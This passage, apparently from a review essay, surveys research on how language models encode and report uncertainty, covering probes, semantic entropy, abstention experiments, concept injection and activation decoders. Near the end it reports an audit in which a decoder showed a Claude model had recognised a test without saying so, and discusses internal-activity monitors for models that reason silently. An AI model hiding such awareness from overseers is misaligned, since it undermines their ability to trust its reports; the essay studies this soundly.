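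A test comparable to the visual search studies would select series where the model's samples have the same centre and spread but different shapes, and check whether the predicted quantiles differ to match those shapes. Language models can produce such shapes. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), a small model that learned from 200 numbers at a time reproduced skewed, heavy-tailed and many-peaked distributions.

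Researchers have recovered full probability distributions from the hidden states of small networks. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used networks trained on sequences from an artificial source that switches between hidden conditions. An ideal observer of the sequence can calculate the probability of each condition at every point, and a linear map from the network's hidden states closely reproduced these probabilities. However, the distribution concerns the source of the data, and these networks are far simpler than a chatbot.

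Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied Llama-3.2-1B, which has a single token for every whole number up to 999. This let them read the model's full distribution for the next number from one set of token probabilities. After the model had seen about 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian, its distribution closely matched that Gaussian. Probes of the hidden states identified which of nine means the Gaussian had, with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. The hidden states also changed smoothly with the Gaussian's standard deviation.

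All the sources were Gaussian, so learning only a mean and a standard deviation could be enough to produce the right shape, as in the 2021 vision experiment. The model's output was also smoother than the 100 numbers it had seen, and Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is biased toward bell curves.

### The spread of meanings among answers

Answers such as Paris and Toulouse have no order and so no quantiles. For these, researchers often measure spread by semantic entropy, a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the grouping, a language model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and the answer joins a group if the two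 imply each other.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Grouping these answers by meaning gives three groups with shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, so the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. The entropy would be 2 bits if all four strings were treated as different answers.

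Because sampling many answers is slow, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict from one hidden state whether a question's semantic entropy will be high or low. The probes work even on the state just before the answer, but they return only one number.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a related measure, also a single summary statistic. It is the probability that two sampled answers agree, which equals the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. For the two "60% sure" models in the earlier example, it is 0.52 for the model with one alternative answer and 0.38 for the model with ten. Given two new questions, linear probes picked the one with more agreement 63% to 78% of the time, across four models and three tasks.

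Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tried to recover more. They sampled 32 answers per question from seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. They then trained a small network to predict the distribution of these vectors from one hidden state at the end of the question. The network's prediction is a mixture of up to ten Gaussians, so it could in principle have one peak at Paris and another at Toulouse.

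The table shows how well the entropy of this mixture and four other signals predicted whether an answer would be wrong. The figures are average AUROCs on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and exam questions (MMLU).

| Signal | Trivia | Exams |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of 32 samples | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Probe for correctness | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Entropy of the predicted mixture | 0.708 | 0.623 |
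| Spread of the 32 answer vectors | 0.699 | 0.647 |

Probes that return a single number predicted errors better than the mixture did, but the mixture can do things they can't, such as score a particular answer. It separated a model's own answer from an answer to some other question with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.99, although it could do this just by recognising the topic. On the harder test of choosing the correct answer from four exam options, it was right 29% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

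The extra peaks showed little sign of helping. The average AUROC on trivia questions rose from 0.648 with one Gaussian to 0.666 with ten, which is small compared with the differences between models and settings. The best result for any model used only one Gaussian. But predicting errors from entropy mainly tests the spread of the distribution, so the mixture could have captured some of its shape without improving this score.

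*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) compares a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a flexible distribution more directly. It uses each to predict the hidden state of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B averaged over an entire answer, and how that average would vary between sampled answers. With 500,000 training prompts, the Gaussian was slightly better on new prompts of the same kind, and the flexible distribution was slightly better on two other sets of prompts. On the original kind of prompt, the Gaussian also ranked prompts better by how much their answers varied (rank correlation 0.83, compared with 0.69). Each prompt had only four sampled answers, which provide little information about the distribution's shape.

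### What correctness probes pick up

A probe for correctness also returns one number, and it is unclear what that number reflects. Yu and colleagues appended possible answers to a question one at a time and recorded the hidden state at the end of each. They trained some probes on pairs of right and wrong answers in which the model gave the right one more probability, and others on pairs in which it gave the right one less. The labels were correct in both cases. In all twelve comparisons on the same test questions, the first kind of probe selected the right answer more often than selecting by average token probability did, and the second kind less often.

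The team also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one as the target. The training data included no answers labelled as right, but the probes still selected right answers, and they beat average token probability on two of the three tests. A probe that appears to detect truth may therefore largely detect which answers the model assigns higher probability.

This comes close to testing whether the hidden state after "Paris" encodes how probable "Toulouse" is. A researcher could append each city in turn and rank the cities by the model's probabilities. But each hidden state is informative mainly about the answer that precedes it, so the ranking combines several measurements.

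### Learning the task from the input

The hidden states in the number experiment also encode the series itself, and the probe was a neural network trained on thousands of series. It might therefore have learned to forecast from the series the way Llama-2 does, even if the hidden states contained no forecast. The comparisons with simple averages rule out only the simplest versions of this explanation.

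John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. A researcher gives every word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model has no reason to encode them, so a high score means that the probe can learn the labels itself. A high score on the real task is stronger evidence that the hidden states encode the information being probed for when the score on the control task is low.

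A control task for number series could train the probe to predict something the model has no reason to compute, such as the product of the second and fifth numbers. Another check would be to train the same probe on the raw numbers instead of the hidden states. Piskorz and colleagues report neither, so their results show that the forecast can be recovered from the hidden states, but not how much of the computation the model had already done.

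Other studies compare probes with predictors that have no access to hidden states:

- *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a linear probe on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On most other sets of questions, it did better than classifiers that used only the text of the question, but not on school mathematics.
- In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. However, another predictor that used only the visible text did about as well across questions.
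- *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used a stronger text-based predictor, with features such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. Adding the probe's score still improved the detection of failures.

He and Jiralerspong found that hidden states from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the average answer states of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own hidden states did. Much of what these probes use therefore isn't specific to the model whose answers they predict, and can come from the question alone. But different models may also form similar forecasts, so the result doesn't show that the models' own states contain no forecast.

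### Faults inherited from samples

A probe trained on a model's sampled answers can at best predict what those samples show. Samples don't reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that such errors remain hard to detect. If post-training has narrowed the model's answers, the probe will learn that narrower range too.

Piskorz and colleagues sampled with a common setting that removes the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the probability at each step. For a number with five tokens, this could remove up to 23% of the original distribution. The outer quantiles therefore describe the model under that setting, and the model's full distribution may have longer tails.

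A probe trained on many questions can correct some of the random error in small samples. For four of the seven models that Phillips and colleagues tested on trivia, the mixture predicted by their probe detected errors better than the spread of the 32 samples it had learned to imitate. When all 32 samples agree, their spread is zero even if the answer is wrong, but a probe can still estimate more uncertainty because answers to similar questions varied. Training on many questions doesn't correct a bias that affects the samples for every question.

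### Whether the model uses the information

Even if a hidden state contains a forecast, the model might not use it. The model could instead compute the later digits from the input again, and a probe's predictions would then match the model's answers even though the probed information had no effect on them. Testing for an effect requires an intervention, as in the experiments on Gemma's confidence ratings.

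Sarfati and colleagues took the hidden states for a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700. This raised the mean of the model's output, but at 500 the distribution was much too wide. When they instead followed the curve formed by the hidden states for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to its original value. But they changed the last layer, where an effect on the output is almost certain, so the experiment is better evidence of how that layer encodes the distribution than of whether the model uses a forecast from earlier layers.

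An intervention may also affect something other than what the probe detects. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, gave Qwen2.5-7B physics problems with irrelevant details, such as the floor area of the laboratory. In half of the 140 problem sets, changing the detail lowered the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. A probe predicted which sets would be affected with an AUROC of 0.760, about as well as a predictor based on next-token entropy (0.727). Disabling four attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, removed the effect on 20 strongly affected sets, while random changes of the same size did almost nothing. The heads therefore contribute to the effect, but the experiment didn't alter the direction the probe found.

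Steering a model along a direction that affects its answers can still mislead researchers about what that direction represents. Yu and colleagues built a steering vector for Gemma 3 4B from the differences between right and wrong answers. Adding it favoured whichever answer the model had already given more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

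## What decisions to answer or abstain reveal

A model's decisions can show which information it uses. If a model may decline a question, its choice depends on its uncertainty, much as search times depended on the colours people had learned, so nobody has to ask how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* and a later study by Kumaran compared such choices with the confidence that models stated about the same questions.

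### Four phases

*Causal Evidence* gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the same 1,000 factual questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. In the first phase, the models had to choose an option. The paper measured token-based confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. In a separate prompt, each model rated its confidence in its answer on the ten-class scale described earlier. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining.

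The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them.

To find the confidence level at which a model switches, the researchers fitted the curve

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence),

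where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They also adjusted for the difficulty of the question. Without that adjustment, the curve crosses 50% at a confidence of −β₀/β₁, the model's implicit threshold. The researchers put it at about 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek, 67.5% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. The figure for GPT-4o is uncertain, because the coefficients they list for a fit on confidence alone imply 56%.

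Token-based confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text did. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstentions unexplained. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.106, where 0 is the score for a prediction based only on the overall abstention rate and 1 is the score for a perfect prediction.

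In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma abstained less, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers attributed 67% of the effect to "confidence redistribution", a shift of probability between the abstain option and the real answers, and another 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

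The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had more probability than any real answer. A shift of probability between them is therefore almost the same as a change in the decision. The steering vector may also encode a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer, because the researchers built it by comparing questions on which the best answer was much more probable than the abstain option with questions on which it was not. The experiment clearly shows that a direction in Gemma's hidden states controls abstention, but less clearly that this direction represents confidence.

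In the last phase, the models were prompted to judge their confidence silently and answer only if they were more than T% sure, with the threshold T ranging from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose and less often when its token-based confidence from the first phase was higher. The two effects were about equally strong.

If a model compared its token-based confidence directly with the threshold, then at a confidence of 80% it would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. The models instead switched at 76% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore abstained about half the time at a threshold of only 46%, even though its token probabilities implied 80% confidence. Gemma hardly abstained with the prompt used for the other models, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made it abstain on every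 question at a threshold of 100%.

### Two signals that agree only weakly

One reason for these mismatches could be that the models don't base the decision on token probabilities alone. The researchers tested whether stated confidence helped predict abstention beyond token-based confidence. The table shows the correlation between the two confidence measures and the pseudo-R² for predicting abstention in the second phase. The controls are difficulty, topic and the availability of relevant text.

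| Model | Correlation | Controls only | With token-based confidence | With stated confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

In all four models, each signal improved the prediction when the other was included. The same was true when the prompt set the threshold, although stated confidence then added almost nothing for DeepSeek (0.002).

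Two noisy measures of one underlying confidence would also correlate weakly, and each would add to the other's predictions, so this alone doesn't show that the signals measure different things. But the less noisy measure should then predict both abstention and correctness better. A single underlying quantity is hard to square with the results for Gemma, where stated confidence predicted abstention better than the other signal did, but predicted correctness worse, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.63.

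The result also differs from the one in vision, where people's uncertainty in explicit reports had no detectable relationship with their uncertainty in search. In these language models, the explicit report helps predict whether the model will answer or abstain, and it adds information that the probability of the chosen answer does not contain.

### Testing the phrase "lossy readouts"

To look for a common source of the two signals, the researchers recorded Gemma's hidden state during the first phase, at the colon just before the answer. In layer 37, linear probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token-based confidence. Adding the other confidence measure to a probe's input explained less than 0.3% more. The researchers conclude that both measures are "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation".

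Token-based confidence is a readout by construction, because the network computes the probabilities of the options from the final hidden state at this position. It is less certain that stated confidence is a readout. The probe left 61% of the variance unexplained, and Gemma gave its rating in a separate prompt that included its answer, so much of the rating may come from later processing.

The evidence doesn't support interpreting "richer" as better informed about the truth. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token-based confidence.

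It could also mean that the hidden state contains more of the answer distribution. The last layer's hidden state must, but the researchers didn't test whether a probe could recover the probabilities of all four options from layer 37. They tested whether the distribution explains why the hidden state predicts abstention so well. After they controlled for both confidence measures, the hidden state still predicted Gemma's later abstentions with an AUROC of 0.77. When they also controlled for the probabilities of all four options, the top option's lead over the second, and the entropy, the AUROC fell only to 0.75.

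Most of the extra information therefore isn't about how probability is spread over the options, and the researchers leave open what it is. The hidden state is richer in that it predicts the decision better than the two confidence measures do. This differs from the finding in vision, where search times revealed the shape of a distribution.

Using that shape would also have helped Gemma little on this task. If all wrong answers are equally bad, the best policy is to answer whenever the probability of being right is high enough, however the remaining probability is divided. A better test would make some errors worse than others. In the earlier drug-dose example, a model that gives 5 mg an 80% probability should be more likely to answer if its main alternative is 6 mg than if it is 50 mg. If its abstentions depended on the alternative but its stated confidence didn't, the result would be much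 closer to the vision result.

### Why the same position can have no effect

In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, which used open-ended trivia questions, interventions at the same colon didn't change Gemma's stated confidence. The question format is one likely reason this differs from the multiple-choice results. By the time the model reaches the colon in a multiple-choice question, it has read every option and could already have compared them, whereas in an open-ended question no answer has appeared yet. Kumaran and colleagues argue that stated confidence reflects how well an answer fits the question, not the signals that produce the answer. The multiple-choice results are consistent with this, because the hidden state at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither kind of confidence.

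The two studies also differ in what they measured. In the multiple-choice study, the researchers steered abstention, which the model expresses in the next token. A rating comes much later, after the model has processed its answer, so the network can re-evaluate that answer even if someone has altered the earlier state. The only evidence linking the earlier state to stated confidence comes from a probe, and both could depend on something else, such as how familiar the options are. Steering this position in multiple-choice questions and then asking for a rating would show whether the rating draws on it.

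### Commitment and correctness

In June 2026, Kumaran tested more directly what stated confidence predicts. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. A later prompt showed the model its answer and had it choose either to commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, or to abstain and reply "I don't know". For each confidence signal, Kumaran subtracted the AUROC for predicting correctness from the AUROC for predicting this decision.

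The average difference for stated confidence was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For token-based confidence, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero across 23 combinations. The table gives the AUROCs for four models that answered factual multiple-choice questions without reasoning and rated their confidence on the ten-class scale.

| Model | Stated: decision | Stated: correctness | Token-based: decision | Token-based: correctness |
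|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.796 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.663 |
| GPT-4o | 0.707 | 0.587 | 0.845 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.653 | 0.557 | 0.673 | 0.734 |

Token-based confidence also predicted the decision better than correctness for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, so the contrast between the signals doesn't hold for every model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the advantage disappeared for both Gemma models when they stated percentages, and almost all of Gemma 4's percentages were 100.

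Four models that reasoned before answering showed the same pattern in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, where its ratings hardly varied. For Gemini 3 Flash, the differences on factual questions and MMLU-Pro were only about 0.04 and 0.05, and their confidence intervals included zero. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token-based confidence in four of the seven combinations where both were available. Token probabilities are a less complete measure of uncertainty in these models, because their reasoning has already settled much of it before they answer.

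Removing the standard prompt's advice to be cautious cut GPT-4o's abstentions on factual questions from 72% to 35%. Stated confidence still predicted the decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness.

This kind of difference can arise even if stated confidence is an honest estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% confidence on half of the questions and 60% on the other half, and abstains whenever it states 60%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But its AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 90% answers are wrong.

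Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token-based confidence could predict, and tested the remainder. In the models without reasoning, the remainder of the ten-class ratings predicted the decision to answer or abstain with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes "commit-readiness", a component tied to commitment that does not come from evidence about the truth.

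The result shows that the ratings and the decisions share something unrelated to correctness, but it doesn't show what that is. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the part unrelated to correctness would be noise and would predict neither outcome. This holds if the noise enters only when the model states its confidence. But if the same noisy estimate also drives the decision, the noise will predict the decision too. For example, a model that overestimated its knowledge of football would rate its football answers too highly and commit to them too often, even though both responses came from its estimate of whether the answers were right. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it is poorly calibrated.

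The hidden states also contain information about the later decision. Immediately after Gemma 4's answer, before any mention of abstaining, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would commit. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. The decision probe's AUROC was about 0.12 higher than that of the three confidence measures combined.

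Along the decision probe's direction, the questions formed two peaks. The smaller peak contained 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. This pattern across questions doesn't mean that any single hidden state represents a two-peaked distribution of answers. Some separation is also expected because the probe was trained to distinguish the questions the model answered from those on which it abstained.

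Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along the direction for stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with the direction for token-based confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along the part specific to token-based confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so each direction can influence the decision separately.

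## How much of their internal activity models can report

Researchers have tested whether models can report more than their confidence, such as how active a chosen direction in their hidden states is or whether someone has altered those states. These experiments help show how detailed a self-report can be, because the researchers know which internal state the report should describe.

### Learning to label one's own activity

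In neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, people see a live score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted it for models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their reporting test has four steps:

1. Choose a direction in the hidden states of one layer.
2. Have the model process short descriptions of moral and immoral actions, average its hidden states over each sentence, and measure how far the average lies along the direction.
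3. Label the sentence 1 if this value is above the median and 0 if it is below.
4. Show the model up to 256 labelled sentences and ask for the label of a new one.

One direction came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much of the variation in the hidden states they explain. Llama 3.1 8B learned to label the moral direction fastest and most accurately. It also did better on the early principal components than on the later ones. On every direction, it was much less accurate than a linear classifier with full access to the hidden states.

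Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the directions a model can report span far fewer dimensions than its hidden states have. They don't estimate the number of reportable dimensions, but they do estimate how many a model can control. In that test, the model had to imitate one of the labels, and the researchers divided the effect on the chosen direction by the average effect on all directions. The ratio was above 1 for the components they tested up to the 32nd, and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. This gives an estimate of 32 to 128 controllable dimensions, about 1% to 3% of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate is rough because the threshold of 1 is arbitrary and the team tested no components between the 32nd and 128th. A model might also be able to report directions it can't control.

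A model may not need access to its hidden states to predict the labels, since it could learn from the text alone that immoral sentences get a 0. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) trained probes on the vectors for the input words, before any layer of the network had processed them. Given the same number of examples, these probes predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as Llama did. The paper also tested Llama on a direction with no obvious meaning, created by training a probe on shuffled morality labels. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

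The second result doesn't show that Llama lacks access to its hidden states, because an arbitrary direction among thousands would be hard to learn from a few hundred examples even with full access to them. But the two results together leave little evidence that the model was reporting on its own activity rather than classifying the sentences.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to how strongly the network favours each of two competing answers, which is closer to uncertainty. For example, a model may have learned that the capital of France is Paris but read in the prompt that it is Rome. Given 30 examples, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B sorted the strength of one answer into three levels with 42% to 54% accuracy. Singh and colleagues' probes were right 48% to 57% of the time, even though they had only the word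 vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The original study also altered the hidden states without changing the text, and the models' labels shifted as expected. Singh and colleagues reply that altering the representation of "Rome" would change any judgement about Rome, including one based only on the input. Under either interpretation, the models were poor at sorting the strength of an answer into three levels.

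*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) includes a control test in which the text can't reveal the target. Four models had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score, and the prompt didn't explain that the score came from a probe of their hidden states. The researchers compared sessions that rewarded opposite directions and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the effects were small and inconsistent across models. This is only indirect evidence about self-reports, because changing a hidden state is harder than describing it.

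### Detecting an injected concept

Concept injection changes a model's hidden states while leaving the text the same. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it on Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the hidden states in one layer. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

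With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never reported one. To check whether the vectors simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and yes answers did not become more common. The experiment could confirm only that the model detected an injection and named the concept correctly, so when Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", it may have made up that detail.

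*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B before and after removing a direction in its hidden states that makes it refuse requests. The table's percentages for Qwen and Llama come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent replies.

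| Model | Injections detected | Detected and correctly named | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The models detected injections much more often than they named the concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess (21%). If the models could partly read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it instead. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it. When the models do name the concept correctly, it may be because the injection itself makes them more likely to say the word. In support of this, placing the concept's name in the model's earlier reply improved naming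 by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection by only up to 11.4.

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and trials without an injection can't show whether injections make a model agree with strange suggestions. In one setting, Qwen under injection claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of its coherent replies. For injections in many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. But Lederman and Mahowald also found layers where Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these false suggestions.

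Gemma uses largely separate parts of its network to detect an injection and to name it. Components soon after the injected layer respond to the disturbance and suppress later components that would otherwise produce the answer "No". The base model lacks this circuit, and reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Post-training therefore made the reports informative. It also suppressed many of them, as the jump from 10.8% to 63.8% shows, so a model that reports nothing may still have detected the injection.

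Singh and colleagues tested whether models can recognise that a concept has been injected. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell manipulated prompts from injections. However, Lindsey found that Claude models could often copy a sentence correctly and also name an unrelated concept injected while they read it. Some models can therefore separate text from injected content in an easier task.

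The open models' detection reports therefore show little more than that something is unusual. Hedging phrases are similarly limited, because most of their information is in whether the model hedges at all.

### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

A self-report can be accurate even if the model inferred it from text that anyone could read. A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't recover from the same text. The standard test trains two models on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it probably has information that the record lacks.

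*Looking Inward* (2024) introduced this test and found that models predicted their own responses to hypothetical prompts better than other models did. Without training, most models did worse than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o was the only one to do better, and only slightly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found that models could learn to explain their own internal features and the effects of changing their inputs or hidden states better than other models trained to explain them, including more capable ones.

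*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour, since the other model predicted it equally well after being trained on it.

Tests of models without special training have mostly been negative. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and then judged whether the temperature setting had been high or low. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than about those of other models. According to Aoki and colleagues, a model that had just written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the setting. But temperature is an unfavourable test, because the program applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network can only infer it from the resulting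 words.

A study of grammar bears more directly on confidence because it uses token probabilities, which come from the network itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. This is consistent with the finding that token probabilities explain little of Gemma's stated confidence.

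Even when a model is clearly better than other models at predicting its own answers, it may be using a simple process. If asked whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, it could work out the answer and check the first letter. No other model could do this as reliably, but this doesn't require describing a hidden state, and it gives only the model's likely answer, without the alternatives. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense, which would require the network to represent facts about its own representations.

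### Translating hidden states into words

If a model can't describe a hidden state, its content may be impossible to put into words, or the model may lack access to that content. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by giving the hidden state to a decoder, a second network trained to turn hidden states into text.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes decoders that answer English questions about a target model's hidden states. The researcher inserts the hidden states into the decoder's prompt in place of ordinary tokens and adds a question. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the decoder is a lightly retrained copy of the target model. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which tokens came before the recorded state.

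Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs no known answers. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser V, turns a hidden state h into a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the hidden state from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error

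‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

so the verbaliser earns a better score when its description contains more of what the reconstructor needs.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that, for three Claude models, the reconstruction recovered about 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. A few sentences can therefore carry much of what a hidden state contains. But the score gives more weight to the directions that vary most, and a small probability on "Toulouse" might lie entirely in the part that is lost. The score also compares only vectors, so a false statement can score well if it helps the reconstructor. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions make false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training doesn't make these less frequent.

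Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's hidden states could reveal knowledge the model hadn't stated, show that a hint had misled it, or expose something it had made up. Several changes, including using hidden states from multiple layers and positions, together improved the results and reduced false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but some fell with further training, so optimising reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful.

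During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a decoder's descriptions of the model's internal activity indicated it had recognised a test without saying so, and they checked such cases with other methods. This shows that something the model left out of its response can be put into words, but not that the model would have been unable to report it if asked. To test that, researchers would have to ask the model and the decoder the same question and compare the answers.

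In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic wants monitors that inspect models' internal activity directly. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about it. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors has become more urgent, which suggests that their reliability is not yet settled.

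In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic team (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looked for the part of a model's activity that the model can report. They identified a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. A pattern can be active without its word appearing in the output. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude names the concepts in this set when asked what it is thinking about, and is less able to report other representations.

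This is the most direct evidence that models can report only a small part of their activity. However, the technique searches for concepts the model is ready to put into words, so its results are partly tied to reporting by design. If the patterns for "Paris" and "Toulouse" were both active, Claude might be able to name both cities, but it would need more than that to report how probable each one was.

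## Training models to report more of what they encode

A model's stated confidence can leave out information either because the model doesn't encode it or because the model encodes it but fails to put it into words. Training can help tell these apart. If a little training makes a model's reports more informative without teaching it new facts, the model probably already encoded the information. But training could also teach the model the new skill of predicting from the question alone whether it will answer correctly.

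### A registered failure and a later rescue

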